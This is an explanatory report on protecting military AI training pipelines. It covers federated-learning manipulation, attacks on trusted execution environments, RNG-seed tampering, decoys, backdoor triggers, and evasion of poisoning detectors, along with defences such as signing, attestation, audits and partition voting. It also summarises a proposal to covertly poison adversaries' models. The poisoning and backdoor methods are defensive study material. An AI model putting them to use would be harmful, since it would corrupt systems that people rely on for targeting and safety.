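In federated learning, sites share changes to the model's weights but not their recordings, so nobody at the central server can check the labels. With ten sites, simple averaging works like this, where Δ is each site's proposed change:

new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) ÷ 10

A malicious site can cancel out the division by multiplying its change by ten. Suppose nine honest sites propose raising one weight by 0.02 and the malicious site proposes lowering it by 3.00:

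average: (9 × 0.02 − 3.00) ÷ 10 = −0.282

changes limited to ±0.05: (9 × 0.02 − 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.013

median: 0.02

Limiting the size of each change, or taking the median, stops this crude attack, but a patient attacker can send small changes that stay within the limit every round. Taking the median can also lose information an army needs. If only one site has seen the enemy's new launcher, its legitimate update will look unusual too, and the median will discard what the site learned.

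The server can also request proof that sites trained correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes spot checks on 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the sites' training steps. At 10 per cent, a site that cheats on one step has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one that cheats on 22 steps has only about a 10 per cent chance (0.9²²). These checks show only whether a site followed the agreed procedure with the data it declared, so a site that follows the procedure with photographs of decoys still passes.

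For equipment that the enemy may capture, it is safer to collect the recordings and train on them at the base, where people can check the recordings. Federated learning makes more sense between allied data centres that can hold each other to a security standard.

### Protecting data while a machine uses it

Encryption on a disk or a radio link stops protecting data once a program needs to read it. On an ordinary server, the recordings and weights then sit unencrypted in memory, where an administrator or an intruder with the same privileges can read or change them. Confidential computing addresses this by having the processor set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory with keys that the server's operating system never has.

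Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software is running in that area. Suppose an army wants a contractor to train on its data without trusting the contractor's administrators:

1. The contractor's server starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes the software as it loads.
2. The army's key server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The graphics processor (GPU) supplies a signed report of its own.
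4. The key server compares the hash with that of the approved training software. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the dataset.

If an administrator had altered the training software, the hash would differ and the dataset would stay encrypted. But attestation, like secure boot, checks the software only as it loads.

The GPU also needs protection, because it does most of the computation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both.

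### How much it slows training

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for the company Confidential.ai, measured how confidential computing affects performance. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, they compared a server with eight B200s with the protection on and off, using the same disks and software. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not test whether it was.

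| Training job on eight B200s | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-weight model that uses only some of its weights at a time | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A 13 per cent slowdown adds about 22 hours to a week of training. Nearly all of the extra time is spent encrypting traffic between GPUs, while the calculations themselves run at full speed. A finished model runs about 1 to 3 per cent slower with good settings, but 30 to 40 per cent slower with some common ones.

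Earlier estimates were far worse. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. After each batch, the GPUs have to combine their proposed changes, and they encrypt or decrypt every piece they exchange. With n GPUs and k exchanges per batch, the number of cryptographic operations is:

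4 × k × (n − 1)

ResNet-50, a fairly small image model, needed 5 exchanges and therefore 60 operations. The language model GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges and 1,704 operations, and took about 42 times as long. Sending the data in fewer, larger pieces cut that to about three times as long. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own code. The B200 measurements are a better guide to the overhead a team would see today.

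Neither result fits a small vehicle classifier very well. Such a model can train on one GPU, which avoids traffic between GPUs. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured between processor and GPU, 9,600 one-megabyte clips would take about a second to load. But each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, and a small model may send many short commands. In a test that imitated a language model writing text, 181 separate commands made each step take 2.4 times as long. Combining them into one recorded sequence reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent, so a team that sees a large slowdown should check its software before attributing it to the hardware.

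The protection slows very large jobs that run across several servers. It blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so traffic between servers takes a slower route through the processors. Asad and Grunseid used a single server and didn't measure this. The protection also slows the swapping of models in and out of a GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that an H100 doing this handled 45 to 70 per cent more work with the protection off.

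### Attacks by people with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas in Intel and AMD processors, SecurityWeek reported. The attack extracted secret keys from current products, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with an attestation key can run an AI job without protection while the remote check still passes. This also defeats NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

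*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacks require both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. Buyers therefore can't count on a patch.

Confidential computing is still worth having in a guarded data centre. Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody enters alone make a physical attack difficult, so the more likely attacker is someone who has taken over the administrators' software remotely, as in the Cloud One breach, and can't touch the hardware. For a contractor or a commercial cloud, the protection is worth a 10 to 13 per cent increase in training time. An army that trains on its own isolated servers, with three administrators it knows well, gains much less.

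If the army's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can use a single stolen attestation key to make a computer anywhere look like a protected one. The key server should accept only listed machines whose location the army has checked.

An enemy who captures equipment can take it to a laboratory and work on it for months. Encrypted memory may delay them, but the army should assume that they will eventually read the model and obtain the keys. A drone should therefore carry only the model it needs and its own unique keys, with no training data and no key that gives access to anything at the base. Once a drone is missing, the army should not treat a successful attestation from it as a reason to trust it.

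### Tampering with a run through its random numbers

A training program uses random numbers to pick the test set, order the remaining examples, crop or flip images, and set the starting weights. The numbers come from a generator that computes a long sequence from a starting value, called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out the whole sequence. Controlling the generator lets an attacker steer the training run without changing any recordings or labels.

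*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reviews earlier attacks of this kind. Changing the order of the examples can slow training, lower accuracy or plant a backdoor. Choosing the "random" changes made to images can also plant a backdoor, without lowering overall accuracy. Another attack uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising examples. By choosing which parts to switch off, an attacker can make the model neglect certain classes. These attacks are forms of what the DoD guide calls logic corruption, and hashes of the dataset don't detect them.

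The researchers also found weak seeds in popular software. Keras, a widely used toolkit for building models, uses a fixed piece of text as its default seed. TensorFlow Federated, a toolkit for federated learning, takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. Sites add this noise so that their partners can't reconstruct recordings from the shared updates. If a malicious partner can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window, and the clock counts microseconds, only ten million seeds are possible. The partner can try them all on its own computers and subtract the noise.

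Prabhu and colleagues built a defence called RNGGuard. Its static mode replaces insecure random functions with safer ones. Its dynamic mode also tests samples of the random numbers to see whether they follow the expected pattern. One pass over a small image dataset took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. A separate test, with noise added for privacy, took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 with it. Letting training continue during the checks and testing only every tenth sequence cut the 571 seconds to 108.

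Statistical tests can't catch an attacker who simply picks a convenient seed. Suppose a dataset has ten recordings of a new launcher, and the program randomly holds back 30 per cent of all recordings for testing. The chance that it holds back all ten is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

That is about one seed in 170,000. A computer can try that many in minutes, and the numbers from the chosen seed look as random as any others. The model would never be trained on the launcher. Per-class scores would show that it missed every launcher, but the team might well blame the small number of examples.

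A simple defence is to stop the trainer from choosing the seed. After the owner signs the dataset, a second organisation picks a random number, and the program computes the seed as a hash of that number and the dataset's root. Everyone involved keeps the seed secret until the run ends and then records it, so that others can repeat the run. The privacy noise needs its own seed, which should stay secret even after the run.

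### Signing the finished model

The team should sign the model as soon as training ends, because a signature protects it only from the moment of signing. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the list of class names. The signature has to cover every file, because if the team signed only the weights, an attacker could swap "truck" and "launcher" in the list undetected.

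The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a model-signing specification in 2025. The signer's program stores a signed manifest of all the model's files in a separate file beside them, so the model doesn't change and old software can still load it.

The format comes from Sigstore, a free system for signing software. It can link a signature to a login, such as a work email account, and it records signatures in a public log. A classified network can't use a public log, but the OpenSSF specification also allows ordinary keys and certificates, so an army can use its own certificate authority and keep a private log.

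A drone should check the model's signature every time it loads the model, not just on delivery. As with the camera's software, the drone should also reject models older than a minimum version.

### Sentry and hashing on the GPU

Someone could still change a model file after a program hashes it on the disk but before the program loads it. Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi that also checks datasets, avoids this by hashing the model after it has reached the GPU's memory. A team can use the same method to hash a newly trained model before saving it, which leaves no time to alter the file before someone signs it.

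Standard hashing is slow for large models because it works through the file from beginning to end. GPT-2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, has thousands of small GPU programs hash them at the same time, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. A model's layers are scattered around the GPU's memory. Hashing them in place is usually faster than first copying them into one place, and for GPT-2-XL it takes 54 megabytes of extra memory instead of 8.6 gigabytes. Sentry can also produce a hash for each layer, which shows whether someone who was supposed to retrain only the last layers also changed the earlier ones.

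Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry hashes models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and datasets up to 180 times as fast. The 269-fold speedup is for SHA-3, which processors handle slowly. In the main tests, the speedup was between 1.1 and 30 times for SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for. A small model gains little in practice. For example, a server that hashes 0.8 gigabytes per second needs only a third of a second to hash ResNet-152, a 270-megabyte image model.

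Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. It also copies the private signing key into GPU memory, which defeats the purpose of keeping that key inside a hardware module. Computing the hash on the GPU and sending only the hash to the module for signing is safer. Neither Sentry's elliptic-curve signatures nor its hashes are on NSA's list, so a US national security system would have to replace both.

### What each kind of evidence supports

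A supplier may offer a signature, an attestation report or a mathematical proof as evidence that a model is trustworthy. The buyer should ask which claim the evidence supports. The claim that a file is unchanged is much weaker than the claim that specific code ran on specific data, and neither means that the model is safe.

| Evidence | The file is unchanged | This code ran on this data | The model is safe | Cost |
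|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes, since signing | No | No | Seconds or less for most models |
| Attestation | Only if the report includes the model's hash | Yes, if the report includes the data's hash and nobody has broken the hardware | No | 10 to 13% more training time in 16-bit |
| Repeat training | Yes, if the two models match exactly | Yes, apart from small rounding differences | No | As much computing again, or less for spot checks |
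| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the hash matches the one in the proof | Yes, within a set tolerance | No | 17 to 31 seconds per training step, for small add-ons |

Attestation by itself identifies the program but not the data. Akgül and colleagues point out that protected hardware alone can't settle a dispute about which data a trainer used. The approved program has to hash the dataset as it reads it, hash the model when it finishes, and have the processor include both hashes in its signed report. Intel's report has 64 bytes for this, enough for a single SHA-512 hash covering both.

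Repeat training doesn't depend on a chipmaker's keys. A second team takes the same data, code, settings and seed, trains again and compares the weights. The results may differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time and computers round after every addition:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The team therefore has to allow for small differences, and a skilled attacker might hide a change within that allowance. Some software can force a fixed order, which slows training but makes an exact match possible on identical hardware.

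Repeating all of the training may take too much computation for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes AFTune, a method for checking fine-tuning with less computation. The trainer works at full speed on ordinary hardware and records cryptographic fingerprints along the way. Afterwards, a protected area in an ordinary processor repeats the parts that the customer selects and reports whether the results match. The customer never sees the weights, so a contractor can keep them secret. Like the spot checks on federated sites, this method can miss a brief change.

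A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data behind it. In Akgül and colleagues' method, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting model and the training rules. The trainer then proves that each step used data from that dataset and changed the weights correctly, and combines these proofs into a single proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes. Anyone can check it in less than a fifth of a second.

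Making the proof takes much longer. Proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. One pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take between 15 and 27 hours. The proof covers only the training of a small add-on to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. The method also replaces some calculations with approximations, so it shows that training followed the rules within a tolerance.

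None of this evidence shows that a model is safe. If the dataset already contained false labels when its owner signed it, the attestation will still be valid, a repeat run will produce the same bad model, and the zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the trainer carried out the training correctly.

For most vehicle classifiers, repeating the whole training run is the most practical check. A model like Dahme's is small enough to train again on a separate machine, perhaps overnight, and doing so needs no special hardware or new mathematics. Attestation is more useful when the model is too large to train twice or when the army can't let its data out of a protected area. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth watching, but today they suit a customer who isn't allowed to see the data and needs to check only a small change to a model.

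## False data that passes every security check

Suppose a drone films a rubber decoy of a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood. Every digital signature on the recording is valid, and two annotators independently label the decoy "launcher". The recording then puts a false example into the training set, as footage of an inflatable tank would.

The resulting model may recognise real launchers as well as before, but it has also learned to identify rubber decoys as real, so crews may later waste missiles on them.

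### Decoys, bad imports and honest mistakes

A signed example can also be false because someone poisoned it before the army acquired it, for instance by relabelling launchers in a public photograph collection. An annotator can produce the same kind of false label by confusing two similar vehicles. Correcting each case requires different evidence.

| What happened | Recording | Label | Who could discover it |
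|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy set out a decoy | Genuine | Fits the picture but not the object | Someone with other evidence about the place |
| Someone poisoned the data before the army acquired it | Possibly altered | Possibly false | Someone with an older or independent copy |
| An annotator made a mistake | Genuine | Wrong | A second annotator |

An enemy might corrupt a dataset in which every label is correct. Suppose the enemy keeps orange panels on the roofs of its supply trucks for a year while drones film them. Annotators correctly label the vehicles "truck", and the model may learn to treat the panel as a strong sign of a truck. On the first day of an offensive, the enemy moves the panels to its launchers so that the model will mistake them for trucks. No check of the files or labels would reveal this attack, though only an experiment could show how well it works on a given model.

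*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, marks eight points at which an enemy could attack a battlefield AI system. At the first, the enemy manipulates the environment to poison the training data. The slides list this separately from interfering with sensors, corrupting their data feed, breaking into the database and altering the model. Authentication, encryption and access control help with those four attacks, but not with manipulation of the environment.

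### Data corruption as a military strategy

The data corruption that Bresnick and Probasco describe as a possible military strategy could already affect systems in wartime use. The US military uses its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, among other tasks, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that support military decisions. A decoy can mislead such a system immediately, without any retraining. If footage of the decoy also enters a training set, the error can persist for years after the decoy is gone.

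The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States covertly poison the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia. The paper gives the personal view of Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer. The operations could begin in peacetime and would come under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action, which would require a presidential finding and notification of Congress.

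Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the enemy's side would have the best chance of success, although recruiting one is the hardest and riskiest method. Small changes spread over a long time would be harder to detect than one large change. Conti expects poisoned data to make errors more likely, especially alongside camouflage and decoys, but not to guarantee them. Even the suspicion of poisoning could help, because an enemy that distrusts its model may go back to slower human judgement.

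Conti also admits that adversaries could retaliate, and that the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. If a poisoned enemy system killed civilians, the enemy might blame the United States. Conti proposes using triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but limiting the errors to those situations may be difficult. In both Dahme's vehicle test and the TNO test, the errors also appeared without the trigger, and an attacker who can't test the enemy's finished model wouldn't know whether it had the same problem.

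The post is an argument for a policy, not evidence that anyone has adopted it.

### Can anyone patch a poisoned model?

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that poisoning differs fundamentally from older attacks on information systems because nobody can "patch" it. Even if the code and its users are all working properly, the model is vulnerable because it learns from examples. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly traces attacks on AI, including poisoning, to "inherent limitations" in current methods.

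Other researchers see poisoning as a more familiar security problem. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, describes machine learning as dependent on shared code, models and datasets, which save developers a great deal of time and money but require trust. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat secret or unauthorised changes to AI systems as a failure of integrity, long one of the three basic goals of information security, along with confidentiality and availability. On this view, most poisoning requires an attacker to get in through a weak password, a careless supplier or an unchecked download, which security teams already know how to deal with.

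The Naval Institute article is right that a poisoned model contains no faulty line of code to replace, because the fault is spread across its weights. But a team can repair the model by removing the false examples and training again, though this is slow. Two of the article's real-world examples don't involve poisoning. Researchers got a Google model to identify a turtle as a rifle, and a Chinese firm steered a Tesla towards oncoming traffic, but both did so by changing the input to a finished model, not its training data.

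The article recommends buying data only from trusted vendors and hiding how the army collects it, which are ordinary supply-chain and secrecy measures. It also advises projects not to share datasets, so that one bad dataset can't affect them all. This could backfire for rare targets. If four projects split 200 launcher photographs evenly, each would have 50, and an attacker would need far fewer false labels to corrupt any one project's dataset.

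Which side is right depends on the attacker. The access argument applies to an intruder who edits the label file, a hacked labelling firm and a dishonest annotator. It also applies to Conti's compromised engineer, who would have to get past code review, narrow permissions and a second approver. The "cannot be patched" argument applies to the enemy with the rubber launcher. In that case nobody modified anything without authority, so Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity doesn't cover it.

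An attacker can try to get false data into a training set by publishing it on the open web. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, points out that conventional cyber operations usually need access to a protected system, while poisoning can enter through normal work such as collecting public datasets or reusing other people's models. A team can keep out false data from the open web by refusing all public data, but few military teams can do without it.

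### Comparing independent sensors

The best way to expose a decoy is to look at it with something other than the camera it was built to fool. A thermal camera can show whether the engine ever warms up. Radar can show whether the object reflects like metal, and a microphone can record whether anything drove there. Suppose a decoy gets past the ordinary camera 90 per cent of the time, the thermal camera 40 per cent and the radar 50 per cent:

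0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18

The three sensors together would miss it 18 per cent of the time only if their failures were independent. An enemy who knows about all three can put a heater and a radar reflector in the same decoy. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells attackers in the agency's tests to consider effects on multiple sensors.

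Watching a launcher over time costs less than checking it with radar. A launcher that hasn't moved in three weeks and has left no tracks in the mud may be a decoy. The team could mark such footage "unconfirmed" and keep it out of training until a second kind of evidence shows that the launcher is real. This will also exclude some real launchers, a serious loss when the army has only ten recordings of them.

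### Auditing labels

In a label audit, a checker takes a random sample of examples and labels them again. Of Dahme's 9,600 clips, 48 had false labels in the main attack. If someone checks 600 clips, each false label has a 1 in 16 chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all 48 is about:

1 − (1 − r ÷ 16)⁴⁸

At 30 seconds a clip, the audit takes five hours. Its chance of success depends heavily on r:

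| Share of false labels the checker recognises | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| One in ten | 26% |

For the rubber launcher the share is close to zero, because the checker sees the same picture as the annotators and gives the same answer. Auditors need the radar trace, the location and the later reports from the site as well as the picture.

Finding a wrong label doesn't show that anyone planted it. If honest annotators get 1 per cent of labels wrong, a sample of 600 will contain about six honest errors and three planted ones. A total of nine instead of six wouldn't raise suspicion, but the pattern of errors might. Errors from fatigue tend to be of several kinds, while Dahme's all turned trucks into cars. If the three truck-to-car errors also came from one account, the team should relabel everything that account touched.

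Software can choose better clips to audit than a random draw. A common method is to run a model over the dataset and have people check the clips where its output differs from the label. A model trained on the suspect data is a poor choice for this. Dahme's poisoned model classified nearly every test truck as a car, so its output would probably match many of the false labels. The output of an older model, trained before the suspect labels arrived, is much more likely to differ from them.

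### Anomaly detection and backdoor scanning

Anomaly detection looks for examples that don't resemble the rest of their class. A typical program passes each audio clip through a trained model and saves the numbers from one of its last layers, which are similar for similar sounds. It then finds the centre of all the clips labelled "car" and flags those farthest from it, which may include a truck mislabelled as a car.

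The program may also flag the first real launcher under a new kind of netting, which is the example the army most needs to keep. People should therefore review what the program flags instead of letting it delete files. But a good decoy resembles a real launcher and may not stand out at all.

The TNO researchers tested existing detection methods on their own photographs of military vehicles. Both specialised poisoning detectors and anomaly detectors from factory inspection performed poorly, so the team built AutoDetect. AutoDetect trains a small network to redraw slices of ordinary pictures, then flags slices that the network redraws badly, such as those containing an artificial patch. It separated clean from poisoned pictures better than the methods the team compared it with. Because it looks for patches, it would miss a false label on an untouched photograph.

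Backdoor scanning examines the finished model. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. If the smallest patch is 400 pixels for "car", 450 for "tank" and 12 for "truck", someone may have planted a trigger for "truck".

The search works best when the trigger is a small patch. It would be less likely to find a trigger like the person with an umbrella in the CIS-BA attack, or one that depends on temperature. Some clean models also have a natural weak spot that looks like a backdoor, so a scan can raise a false alarm.

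Trusted test sets can catch faults that a scan misses. The army records vehicles that its own people have touched, including captured ones, and stores the recordings away from the training team. Scoring each class separately shows which types of vehicle the model misidentifies. The set should also contain known decoys. If the model rejects all 30 decoys in the set, it could still accept nearly 10 per cent of similar ones, since a model with a 10 per cent error rate would reject all 30 about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰).

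### Training many models and taking a vote

A team can also limit the effect of a few false records by dividing the dataset into 50 partitions, training a separate model on each, and having the 50 models vote on every new recording. Each record can affect only the model trained on its partition, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 34 models answer "truck" and 16 answer "car". In the worst case, each altered record moves one vote from "truck" to "car". After k altered records the vote is:

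truck: 34 − k

car: 16 + k

Eight altered records leave the vote at 26 to 24, so "truck" still wins. Nine make it a 25 to 25 tie. If ties go to "truck", the guarantee covers nine altered records; otherwise it covers eight. With ten, "car" could win 26 to 24.

The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, which no detector can offer. But even when all 50 models agree, their vote is certain to survive only 24 or 25 false labels, about half of Dahme's 48. Surviving 48 for certain would take at least 96 models, all in agreement. Splitting Dahme's 182 training trucks among 96 models would give each fewer than two on average. Even with 50 models, each would get only three or four and might hardly recognise trucks.

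Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi tested the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. For at least half of the test images, they could guarantee that adding nine pictures to the training data would not change the answer. For attacks that change only labels, they first let every model learn from all the pictures without labels, then gave each model the labels from its own partition. The guarantee then held against more than 300 changed labels. This version suits an army that has plenty of recordings but doubts the firm that labels them.

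If a team assigns clips to partitions at random, an hour of footage of one rubber launcher could end up in all 50 partitions and change every vote. Keeping all the footage from one site in one partition would limit the decoy's effect to a single vote. Partitioning does not protect against a backdoor in the ready-made model if all 50 models start from it.

### How well the defences hold up

Many published defences, including Hou and colleagues' radar defence, have faced only attackers who made no attempt to get around them.

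Attackers who know the defence can do far more damage. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang designed poisoned examples to get past several common anomaly detectors at once. Adding such examples, equal to 3 per cent of the training data, raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent. The same detectors stopped older attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The experiments used fairly simple text models, and newer detectors may do better, but the result is a good reason to distrust any test in which the attacker doesn't know the defence.

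*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre (no relation to the DARPA programme), a defence against inputs altered to fool a finished model. A top security conference had accepted the defence, which reportedly held the best attacks to an 11 per cent success rate. Correcting one line of its code raised that rate to 100 per cent. The original tests had left out attacks designed specifically to defeat Sabre. The lesson also applies to defences against poisoned training data.

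A military team may struggle even to get a defence running. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 35 published defences, including some against poisoning and some that protect privacy. Eleven had no public code, and four more didn't fit the researchers' tests, mainly because they work on tabular data instead of images. Of the remaining 20, the researchers reproduced the results of 14, and bugs stopped the other six from running.

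Defences can also weaken each other. Sharma and colleagues trained an image model to resist small distortions in its input and then applied a method that removes backdoors. At least one of the two protections became noticeably weaker, but removing suspicious examples before training worked well with the same distortion training. The researchers used small pictures of everyday things, so a team with thermal or radar images has to test its own combination.

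None of these figures supports relying on a single detector. A label audit and a trusted test set are less sophisticated, but people can see how they work and how they fail.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI models in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to reduce that uncertainty by building a red team, a group that attacks real systems as an enemy would. Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the environment, the sensors and the data pipeline.

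The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make a drone's missions fail. Bastian's slides give a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a standard scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. With equal weights, a quick attack that halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5, T = 0.2, C = 0.2) scores 3.3. A slow poisoning attack that nearly stops it (P = 0.1, T = 1, C = 0.2) scores only 2.3. The measure could undervalue the slow attacks that Conti recommends, depending on the weights DARPA chooses.

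DARPA has promised to test poisoned data pipelines, but doesn't guarantee that the teams being attacked will retrain on the poisoned data. If they don't, the exercise won't show how the data would have affected a model. The programme also assesses weaknesses rather than defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the system's owners.

No SABER results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, so much of the work is probably still to come. SABER is classified at the secret level and DARPA must approve anything its researchers publish, so outsiders may never see the most useful findings.

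### Recovering from poisoned data

Suppose soldiers finally reach the wood and find a deflated launcher. As an article from the U.S. Army War College notes, people can in principle verify what a vehicle classifier reported and retrain it if it was wrong. The team might proceed as follows:

1. Put an earlier model back on the drones, one trained before anyone filmed the decoy.
2. Use the provenance log to find every recording of that site, from every sensor, along with crops and other copies.
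3. List the models trained on those recordings.
4. Find any labels that those models proposed for newer recordings, and have people check them.
5. Return to the last clean version of the dataset and reapply later changes that don't involve the suspect records.
6. Retrain, and test the new model on the trusted set and on the decoy footage.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. If the bad model has been suggesting labels for six months, its mistakes may have spread to thousands of recordings made nowhere near the wood.

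Retraining should begin from weights that predate the false data, because training the bad model a little more on clean examples may not remove what it learned. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further clean training weakened a backdoor only slowly. If a team trained 50 models on separate partitions of the data, nine bad records can have affected at most nine of them, so the team can retrain those and keep the rest.

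Sometimes the team knows that a model is faulty but not when the false data arrived. If the team has a test that exposes the fault and 24 monthly versions of the dataset, it can train a new model on the version from the middle month. If the new model has the fault, the false data arrived by that month, and otherwise it arrived later. By halving the range each time, the team can find the month in about five training runs, which is practical for a small vehicle classifier.

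No such test exists for a suspected backdoor with an unknown trigger. The team can't tell whether any version is clean, so it has to either accept the doubt or rebuild the dataset from recordings and labels it can check again.

The footage of the rubber launcher is still worth keeping. With the label changed to "decoy", it can help train the next model to distinguish decoys from real launchers.

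## What armed forces require and whether it is done

Before a US unit can use a vehicle classifier, a senior official has to accept its security risks. The official mostly applies general rules for computer systems. DoD and Congress have recently begun adding rules for AI.

### How an AI system gets permission to operate

The approval is called an authorisation to operate, and an authorising official grants it. Under DoD's Risk Management Framework, a team prepares, rates the harm a breach could cause, selects security controls, puts them in place and has an assessor check them. The official then decides whether to authorise the system, and the team monitors it while it is in use.

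In its July 2025 AI guide, DoD divides an AI system into the infrastructure and the model. The infrastructure, meaning the servers, cloud service or onboard computer that runs the model, must be authorised. The model doesn't need its own authorisation but goes through a separate review called Assess Only, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's file. The machines used for training must also be authorised.

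Adding a model to an approved system usually requires no new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one. This makes frequent retraining practical, because a drone unit can load an updated classifier without repeating the whole authorisation process. It also means the Assess Only review may be the last chance to stop a poisoned model.

Suppose an annotator has relabelled 48 trucks as cars. DoD's process gives the team and the official four chances to deal with the attack:

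1. **Rating.** The team judges how much harm a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability would do. A team that thinks its photographs are harmless because they are public may rate integrity too low and end up with weaker controls.
2. **Controls.** DoD lists about 200 controls for the development stage. The closest to this attack are separation of duties, a second person's approval of changes, integrity checks and logs that tie each action to a person. A shorter list for acquiring AI adds provenance.
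3. **Evidence.** The team collects scan results, code reviews, a component list, test results and a record of where the model came from and how it was trained.
4. **Decision.** An assessor reviews the file and sends it to the authorising official, who can approve the system, refuse it or approve it with conditions. A plan then tracks each unresolved weakness until the team fixes it.

Approval by a second person is the control most likely to catch the false labels, but DoD lists it under configuration management, which many teams will take to cover only code and settings. If the team doesn't apply it to labels, the file can be complete even though the dataset is poisoned. The development list also includes a control for filtering a system's output but not the matching one for validating its input. Input validation would probably accept a false "car" label, though, as a gateway's filters would.

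Test results could still expose the attack. DoD wants officials to consider them but doesn't hold officials responsible for a model's performance. In its guide, DoD doesn't ask for a separate score for each class. If an official sees that the old and new models have the same overall accuracy, as in Dahme's experiment, the official has no obvious reason to object.

### What the guide leaves open

The guide is advice on tailoring existing rules, so teams must still get an authorisation but can choose which of the suggested controls to use. DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough for a model, so two officials could reach different decisions on the same file.

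It also doesn't cover zero trust or apply to systems already in operation. DoD asks their owners to use it for upgrades where feasible and in annual reviews, but a classifier that entered service in 2023 could stay in use even if nobody ever signed its training data.

The process behind the guide is also changing. In September 2025, DoD announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework with more automation and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches its five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) to the old framework's steps, so it is clear where most of the guide's advice fits.

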